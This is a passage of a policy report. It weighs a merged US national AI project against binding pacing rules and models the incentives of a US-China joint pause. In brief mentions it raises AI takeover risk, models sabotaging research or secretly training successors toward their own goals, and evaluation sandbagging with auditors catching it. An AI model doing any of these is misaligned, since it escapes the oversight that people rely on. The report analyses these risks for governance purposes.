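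Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. Its main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any company now has, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would be closer to the president. A small group could use the project to seize power, perhaps by giving the AI secret loyalties (hidden instructions to serve particular people).

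*Situational Awareness* makes nearly the opposite argument. Aschenbrenner thought private companies were the greater danger, because a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that democracies control their armed forces through laws, courts and a chain of command, and that they don't keep nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies own them.

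Aschenbrenner and Forethought compare the single project with different alternatives. Aschenbrenner compares it with companies that have weak security and little oversight, while Forethought thinks the government could regulate several companies fairly well. In trusting American institutions, Aschenbrenner also assumes they could still restrain a project that has superintelligence. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances, and says it has seen no convincing answer.

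Forethought suggests a design that would limit the project's power. The project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. This would put the most expensive stage of development under one management. But the companies could keep racing in the later stages, so the project would only partly control the pace of development.

Whether a merger would reduce theft is also disputed. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought expects China to attack it harder and earlier, and therefore thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China.

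For the national lead, though, five companies that China could steal from may be worse than one. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best model to China in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. Because the companies are so close in capability, any one theft would wipe out most of the American lead. A single merged project would be worse only if its risk of theft were over 41 percent. Forethought's best reply is that the government could provide or require strong security at all five companies.

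Forethought also argues that competition can improve safety. Rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. A merged project could keep several safety teams with different methods, but the same managers would decide which methods to keep. Forethought says it doesn't know whether these benefits outweigh the competitive pressure to cut corners. Most of the benefits come from having a few serious competitors, so merging five companies into two or three might preserve them. But by Gan's figures, such a merger could add very little time.

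Finally, Forethought expects a merger to provoke China into speeding up and centralizing its own work. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would pool its chips even while American compute remained divided among companies. If that assumption is right, keeping the American firms separate wouldn't stop China from centralizing, and a merger would do less harm than Forethought fears.

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's paper puts the risk of a misalignment catastrophe below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. If the risk is that low, a few extra months of safety work can prevent only a limited amount of harm, and the danger of dictatorship may well outweigh that benefit. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk are several times higher, and someone who accepts them has more reason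 to accept some concentration of power in exchange for time. But that trade makes sense only if the merged project uses the time for safety.

### Would a national project stop?

Setting up the project could use up some of the lead before any safety work began. *Situational Awareness* notes that Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, but the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. The physicist Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. A merger of AI companies would require security checks, new managers and probably new offices. If this halted research for three months, China would close about 40 percent of its gap in the six-month example, and safety research would stop for those months too.

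The project's managers would no longer lose customers to an American rival whenever they delayed a model. But a government would probably own or direct the project, and it might care most about staying ahead of China. Forethought warns that a merger could make a pause politically harder even if it lengthened the lead, because the government would have justified the merger as a way to beat China. The commission named its proposal after the Manhattan Project, a wartime program to build the atomic bomb first, which suggests this concern is realistic.

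A cautious government would also be reluctant to use the whole lead. If it kept half, it could stop for only three or four months, though that is still more time than any American company had alone.

Aschenbrenner described how hard the decision might be. In his scenario, officials see ambiguous test results and consider delaying the next training run by three months to be more confident of its safety. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He wrote that he was "not confident" a government project would handle such choices well, although he thought start-ups would do worse.

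The government could reduce this problem by setting the conditions for a stop before it created the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes direct government control and proposes seven safety features. Congress could, for example, require the project to pass specified alignment tests before each large training run, and give the decision to officials who don't answer to the armed forces. The project would then pause before each of these runs unless the officials allowed it to continue.

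Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda suggest a government-sponsored project designed to put safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, they found that such a project could make private competitors more cautious too. It would compete alongside the companies, so it wouldn't require a merger or concentrate all development in one place. But the companies could still overtake it, so it wouldn't make the whole national lead available for safety work.

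## Could one rule for all American developers do the job without a merger?

A law that limited the speed of every American developer would let the country use its lead over China for safety without merging the companies. The United States has no such law. Six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026, but these don't cover speed. Researchers and executives proposed limits in the second half of the year. Their proposals differ in what they restrict, how inspectors would check compliance and how much of the lead they would use up.

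### Why a voluntary pledge is unstable

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Under a common rule the rivals slow down too, so each company keeps its position. No company has to give up its managers, investors or models, as it might in a merger.

A promise between the companies could in principle do the same, but each would gain by breaking it. Suppose the three labs in Gan's model have all promised to go at the pace that is best for them as a group. Any lab that secretly finishes a month early gains about 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, as in the earlier example, and loses only about 0.08 percent through the added risk of catastrophe.

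A law can remove the temptation with a fine. In this example, about 2.7 percent of the company's value for each month gained would be enough if inspectors caught every violation. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $27 billion a month, and the fine would have to double if inspectors caught only half of the violations. These amounts depend on how strong Gan assumes the competition is, but a law with small fines would deter violations little better than a promise would.

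Gan also describes a way to end the race without limiting speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead of the others, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the best common rule. Gan mentions that Chinese developers could read the findings too, but leaves this out of the model. Full publication would give away much of the national lead.

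### From the July letter to Amodei's September essay

In the spring of 2026, the White House was still treating the lead over China as a reason to avoid binding rules. In May, President Trump canceled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier AI because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quoted him saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He later signed a version that relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

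In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions could respond. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also listed pre-release testing and chip export controls among the measures he thought could appeal to both parties.

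Then in July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Because the letter was a request for tools, people who disagreed about when to slow down could sign it. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project had turned the idea into proposed domestic rules.

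In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown. The common rule is in the second of the essay's three steps, which proposes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" in democratic countries. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

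Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Companies that slow down together keep their relative positions, so coordination preserves commercial advantage. But it doesn't secure the national lead, because a rule for companies in democratic countries leaves Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. Amodei addresses this in the third step, which he later summarized as seeking cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In his plan, the slowdown at home uses some of the lead, and the chip controls are meant to keep China from catching up in the meantime.

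He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. That is longer than the national lead, which he put at 6 to 12 months at most in November. American companies could make that lead last longer by slowing down rather than stopping, but gaining two years would probably require China to slow down as well.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a marginal advantage in one frontier model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter. If such an advantage wouldn't lead to domination, the United States could safely use nearly all of its lead for safety, but if even a brief Chinese lead would be decisive, a cautious government would keep a large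 part in reserve.

Amodei compared the evaluators in his first step to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators have the same weakness as the voluntary pledge, because they can discover that a company has sped up but can't make it slow down. Amodei had partly anticipated this objection by asking governments to require other companies to admit evaluators too.

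### The White House Accord

On September 29, two weeks after the essay, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the companies also said they would work to stop their AI from hacking into other systems. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms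 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so each lab in Gan's model gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. To estimate the most this could achieve, Gan raises the share of compute that every lab spends on safety research.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute that racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule |
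| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 67.5 percent | 5.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 54 percent | 4.1 percent |

Five times as much safety research cuts the risk by about 21 percentage points. But safer AI makes speed less risky for the labs, so they race faster and cancel some of that reduction. If audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, the faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain.

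The model probably exaggerates this reaction because its labs earn nothing from customers during the race. In the last row, racing labs put all their compute into safety and capability research and leave none for customers, which no real company could afford. Gan also doesn't assess how well the audits would work.

The Accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce. A government can't enforce a limit on how companies use their compute unless somebody can inspect that use, and companies that have already let in outside auditors would need less time to prepare. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Doing so would make the audits compulsory, but Congress would have to add a speed limit separately.

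### Amodei's November proposal

Amodei's second essay, from the end of November, outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI in an uncontrolled loop), and a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

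This wait is a longer, compulsory version of the 14-day wait that Anthropic imposed on itself. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by a total of 126 days, or about four months. Even if China lost no time, the delay would roughly equal the shortest current estimate of the national lead. On most estimates, the wait alone would therefore not use up the lead, but it would provide far less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

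Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answered the usual objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down, that it has to weigh competition against the need for safety, and that it has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. To slow China down, Amodei backed the MATCH Act (as part of the annual defense bill), the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

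In early 2025 he had wanted the country to lengthen its lead first. He was now asking the government to use the existing lead and protect it at the same time, with separate laws for each.

He also wanted any federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and to keep companies that obeyed it liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Four ways to limit the pace

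The AI Futures Project published proposals in August that give more detail about what a government would measure. The group calls them tentative and recommends starting with the simplest and moving to better ones as officials gain experience. It would use either the second option or the third, not both.

| Option | What the government limits | What inspectors check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | All improvement of frontier models | That all compute goes to customers |
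| Compute floors | Research compute, by reserving 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety | How each company uses its compute |
| Model-age limit | Use of models less than about nine months old for AI research | What each model is working on |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk of an irreversible catastrophe per month | Outside assessors' estimates for each company |

A pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none to train new models. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, and the AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose it today with little preparation. Some progress could continue, because staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently and companies could collect training data to use as soon as the pause ended. A pause would also use up more of the US lead than any other option. The project estimates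 that China would catch up in about a year, and it treats the pause as a stopgap until officials have a better rule ready.

**Compute floors.** The government sets minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research, which gets whatever is left, 5 percent in the example. The company can still earn money from its customers. The obvious way to cheat is to have a friendly customer use the model to produce training data and sell it back. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on customers' data. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check the accounts, and whistleblowers could be enough if the penalties were harsh.

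The safety floor is harder to enforce, because much research serves both safety and capability. The project would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code produced with the safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund that research alone, while all its competitors shared the benefit. This applies Gan's point about publication to one part of a company's work. If companies had to publish too much, though, they might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments to protect them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The project would start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

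The project assumes that some of the safety work would still improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research would. Capabilities would then advance as if the companies spent 10 percent of their compute on capability research, instead of the 50 percent in Gan's race. By Gan's formulas, the dangerous period would last about 28 months instead of 18.

How much of the American lead would be lost depends on how much China relies on American work. With 10 percent of compute, American research would run at about 45 percent of full speed. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, a six-month lead would shrink to just under two months and stay there. On Parrack's less favorable figures, China's own research runs at 53 percent of full American speed, so China would catch up after about two years, before the American companies had finished.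 Publishing safety research would reduce the lead further because Chinese developers could read it.

A **model-age limit** would let a company finish and sell a new model, but require it to do its own AI research with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, and matters more as AI takes over the work. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can therefore accept it, because it would have little effect if they are right. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. The public would get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society some warning.

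Inspectors would need to judge whether a model is doing AI research, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do so with practice. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is the same kind of limit but shorter. One risk to the national lead is that a Chinese developer could open an account and use a new American model for its research months before the model's maker could. American companies would have to find and close such accounts for the rule to work as intended.

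A **risk ceiling** would limit the estimated danger itself, while the first three options limit things related to danger. Several independent assessors would study each company from inside and estimate the chance that its plans for the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and stop a company from going over the limit. A company could then move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was ten times less efficient. If a company caught a model trying to train the next one to serve the model's own goals, it would have to withdraw the model, whereas the other rules would only have slowed the company down.

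In the project's example, three companies running at full speed create a total risk of 75 percent, which the ceiling would reduce to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The project converts this to about 1 percent per company per month, which is right if the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If the rule stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow each company only about 0.6 percent a month. A fixed monthly ceiling would allow more total risk the longer the companies took, so officials would have to lower it as the period grew.

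Even 1 percent is very high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The project also expects that companies would press assessors to find their AI safe, and that a hostile official could use the assessors' judgment to punish one company. Compute floors are harder to abuse in this way because the same percentage applies to everyone.

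### When China keeps racing

The AI Futures Project argues that domestic rules would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models and methods to copy. The effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from diffusion. If the share is 80 percent, compute floors that held American research to 45 percent of full speed would slow Chinese progress to a little over half its present speed within a year. If Chinese developers relied entirely on their own work, the American rules wouldn't slow them.

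The effect also depends on when in the dangerous period a rule slows the Americans. In separate work on a race between two countries, Gan found that some domestic rules make the leader's own AI less dangerous but increase the danger to the world if a follower keeps racing. A monthly risk ceiling and a lag on using new models for research both do this because they take effect late. The leader moves quickly through the early stages, when its models look safe or do little of the research, and slows down near the end. By then the follower has had very capable models to copy and can race through the most dangerous stage while the leader waits. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower has less to copy throughout.

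Yet for safety inside the leading country, the AI Futures Project prefers a late delay, because it thinks time is most valuable near the end, when the risks are highest and capable AI can help with alignment research. It criticizes compute floors because they add most of their time at low levels of capability. In Gan's formulas, with 10 percent of compute going to capability research, the dangerous period grows by about ten months, and more than nine of those come before AI is halfway between the first and last milestones. The companies gain less than one extra month in the second half, which contains three-quarters of the danger at full speed.

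The early months still help in Gan's model because safety researchers learn equally fast at every stage, and what they learn early also helps make later models safer. If researchers learn much less about later models by studying early ones, the early months help less, and compute floors lose much of their advantage. Today's models are far more informative than those of 2023, as Amodei argues, but nobody knows how much researchers can learn from them about systems that surpass the best human experts.

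The project accepts that if companies can't prevent theft or distillation, spending more time at lower capability levels might be better than what it recommends, because competitors would have less to take. American companies are in that position now. For a government that expects China to continue at full speed, this is a good reason to begin with compute floors, and to wait until it has improved security or reached an understanding with China before adopting a rule that takes effect late.

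A government could also combine the two kinds of delay by tightening the floors as models improve. The project suggests that officials measure the capability of companies' internal models, partly with private tests, and adjust the percentages to match. Companies would have a motive to make their models do badly on these tests, but the project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested skills and examining how the companies had trained them.

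### Who could impose a common rule?

Companies can't easily set such a rule themselves, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to improve products more slowly could look like a cartel. The Department of Justice judges qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan thinks this leaves room to treat agreements on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but admits that the model doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. Gan also notes a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the Accord's regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

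If the companies had legal permission to cooperate, trusted risk assessments might let them do so step by step. Each could reduce its own risk a little, see whether the others followed, and speed up again if they didn't. The AI Futures Project considers this possible but very fragile, since any one company could restart the race. A government rule avoids both the legal problem and the fragility, since it binds every company without any agreement between them.

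It is less clear how much the government can do without Congress. The AI Futures Project says the United States could start pacing without any foreign country's consent, but that some of its proposals may need congressional approval. Creating an agency with the power to compel audits probably would need it. The project also says state enforcement might be enough for some of the rules. A federal law that overrode state laws could therefore remove one way of imposing a common limit.

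By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

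Only the last of these contains a common rule on speed. Requiring approval before release, as Schiff's bill does, delays sales, but a company could keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. This matters because, in Gan's model, labs compete over when they develop AI, regardless of what they have on sale.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's full-speed example. The project's members give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering, the point at which they are confident that aggressive pacing should begin. If the earliest date is right, a law passed in 2027 could take effect after most of the dangerous period was over.

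Opponents in the administration have objected to the motives behind such laws as well as their effects. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would shape the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a limit that slows everyone equally also preserves the leading company's lead. Karpf, who wants stronger regulation, also objects to letting the industry write it.

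However, this objection is about who designs the rule. Researchers with no model to sell, as well as chief executives, have argued for a limit that binds all companies. Legislators could answer Sacks by having people outside the industry draft and enforce the rule, and by choosing a limit, such as a compute floor, that leaves officials little room to favor anyone. They could also let a company that is slightly behind catch up before the limit takes effect.

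Public opinion is a smaller obstacle than the administration. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55 percent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 percent worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. At the time of the Accord, Trump was considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety but hadn't chosen its members.

The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now. Some think it clearly should, while others expect little benefit until AI does more of the research. An early start could use up lead that the country will need later, but a government that waits for an agreed warning sign may recognize it too late or be too afraid to act. All of them support an immediate small-scale trial, and their first choice is a rule that reserves 5 to 20 percent of each company's compute for published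 safety research. Such a trial would use up little of the lead and would show whether inspectors can check how a company uses its chips.

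## Does seeking a lead make China bargain or race harder?

China may respond to an American lead by negotiating or by trying harder to catch up, though this report has so far treated China's research effort as independent of what Americans do about their lead. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which response is more likely. Chinese officials called for cooperation while condemning American attempts to stay ahead, and China showed few public signs of racing to superintelligence. Gan's model of an agreement suggests that a lead makes cheating easier to deter but can give the country behind less reason to join.

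### Bargaining from ahead

In May 2026, during President Trump's summit in China, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, he said this was possible only because the United States was in the lead. Aschenbrenner made a fuller version of this argument in 2024, proposing that the United States build a healthy lead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei's September plan also included both a wider lead and cooperation with China.

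A country that is far behind has little chance of winning a race, so it might prefer a deal. But it might also see the leader's caution as its best chance to overtake. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the countries are nearly level and neither greatly fears losing control of AI, both race. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. Both prefer to pause regardless of what the other does only when both think losing control of AI would be much worse than losing the race.

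In this model, a lead gives the leader, but not the follower, a reason to be careful. Bessent's protocol would therefore depend more on how dangerous Chinese officials think AI is than on how far ahead the United States is.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They assume, as people who favor racing usually do, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

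If both assumptions are true, China has as much reason to fear coming second as the United States does. It could steal American research to keep pace. If American security prevented that, China would have a reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might hide its progress, but it would struggle to conceal such large data centers. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety.

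Katzke and Futerman add that AI that could defeat any army would probably have improved extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Its owners could also overpower their own government.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back than race as long as it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even inspections that are far from perfect could give it enough assurance.

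The argument is strongest against a lead that the United States openly seeks in order to dominate China. It is weaker if AI brings only gradual military benefits, because China would then have less to fear from coming second. Katzke and Futerman also accept that the United States can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, though Chinese officials would have to be able to tell the two apart.

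War is the least certain step. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Until then, theft and faster development seem more plausible responses to an American lead.

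### What Chinese officials and state media said

Amodei's September essay was a small test of how China reacts when an American proposes both slowing AI down and holding China back. Two days after he published it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

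Accounts of the Commerce Ministry's response differ. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that the ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The Associated Press instead linked the ministry's remarks to the American accusation that Chinese companies were distilling American models. The ministry called that accusation groundless and said the United States wanted to monopolize the AI industry.

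State media were harsher. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In a Global Times article that People's Daily reprinted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Another commentator, Ma Jihua, doubted that any company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

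These commentators don't set Chinese policy, but their complaint points to a practical problem for Amodei's plan, which is that Beijing could easily dismiss a safety proposal as containment if it comes with chip controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if the United States also restricts China's access to chips.

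However, the reaction doesn't show that China would have accepted a slowdown without the controls. China also objected to American restrictions unrelated to pacing. In October, the Commerce Ministry opposed an order for US federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In November, it threatened countermeasures if the United States kept its new limits on rented chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

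### What China has done

The two governments were at least willing to talk. Trump and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI governance on September 24, four months after Bessent announced the protocol. But the announcement and the planned discussion fall far short of an agreement with inspections. They also don't show that the American lead made China willing to talk, since China has its own reasons to worry about AI. The head of its Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

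Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" have created almost all of the story that China is racing, and warn that China might feel forced to race if that story becomes widely accepted.

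Two of China's choices in 2026 support their view. Beijing kept hundreds of thousands of H200 chips out of the mainland, although Chinese developers could have used them to catch up sooner. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, two months after Amodei's essay. A country in a secret race would probably not have allowed that release.

Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. This was a company's plan, not the government's, but the American race is also mostly between companies. Beijing's reason for restricting foreign chips may be that it expects a long race and is putting independence first. Its priorities could also change, and outsiders might not see a secret project.

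### What a joint pause offers each country

If the two governments did want an agreement, each would need a reason to join and a reason not to cheat. Gan models this as a game in which each country either pauses its frontier research or continues in secret.

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for full strategic control. The countries share control equally if both pause or both continue, but a country that continues alone and isn't caught gets all of it. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one continues and 40 percent if both do.

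| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It continues and the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries continue | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the other continues | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher if both pause than if both race. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower costs. But without monitoring, each country does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other continues. Both therefore race, and each gets 1.0.

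This is a prisoner's dilemma, whereas Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma. The difference comes from how dangerous it is to win alone. By Gan's formula, if a lone developer's chance of catastrophe were above 34 percent instead of 20 percent, cheating would be worth less than 2.5 and neither country would want to cheat on a partner it trusted. Governments that disagree about how hard AI is to control will therefore disagree about how much monitoring they need.

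A joint pause can also last longer than an American one, which has to end when China catches up. In Gan's separate simulation of the two countries' development, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if both stop for 24 months, compared with 29 percent if the United States stops alone for 12. But if the slower country's project stayed dangerous until it was also finished, the chance of catastrophe with the 24-month joint pause would be 79 percent.

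### How much monitoring deters cheating

If inspectors catch one country cheating while the other still has time to respond, the other restarts its own research, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then also gets 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it hoped for.

If *q* is the probability that inspectors catch a cheater in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This equals the 2.5 from an honest pause when *q* is about 0.32, so inspectors need to catch only about a third of cheaters in time to remove the incentive to cheat.

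The monitoring this takes depends on how long they have. Gan assumes that inspectors looking for a secret project succeed at an average rate of *m* times a month, so the probability that they find it within *w* months is

*q* = 1 − e^(−*mw*)

At the start of the pause, China needs 12 months to catch up with the American models, so the United States has 12 months to respond. A 32 percent chance of detection within 12 months requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

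Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*, so this level costs about 0.86. That is less than the 1.5 each country gains from the pause, but about 68 percent of attempts to cheat would still succeed. If a government insisted on catching 90 percent of cheaters in time, monitoring would cost about 5.2, more than three times that gain. The agreement therefore works only if governments are satisfied that cheating isn't worthwhile, even though a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

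### Why the agreement becomes harder to keep

Neither country's models improve during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, so a secret project that starts after 24 months has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day, and its own research is four times as fast.

China's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over those two years. It falls by less than a factor of four because China also learns from American AI models, and in this model more chips don't speed up that learning. Inspectors then have less than half as long to find a secret project, so they have to look about twice as hard.

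The table shows what the pause is worth to each country after it pays for enough monitoring to deter cheating. A country stays in the agreement only if this is at least 1.0, the value of a race. The last column is calculated from Gan's results.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Value at Gan's monitoring cost | Value if monitoring costs half as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 2.07 |
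| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1.60 |

At Gan's cost, cooperation is supportable until month 18.9, when the time to respond reaches 6.9 months and the value falls to 1.0. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would think it worth the cost.

If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can sustain cooperation through month 31.8. That limit comes from the schedule rather than a failure of deterrence. Gan's planned pause ends at month 36, so after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the United States restarted, and the game stops applying. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't agree even at the start.

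Slow decisions also shorten the agreement. If a government needs two months to restart its research after discovering a cheater, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The limit also moves to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of six. Governments could therefore prolong a pause by limiting new chips as well as research. In this model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if neither country added compute.

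The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. The game also assumes much lower risks than Gan's simulation does. With the simulation's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the United States would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheater, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, but even then cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

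Gan also assumes that China gains its advantage as soon as it passes the paused American models. But China could pass them and still lose the race, as in the earlier case of a three-year American stop. If only the final milestone mattered, China would have much less to gain by cheating.

### When the two countries are nearly equal

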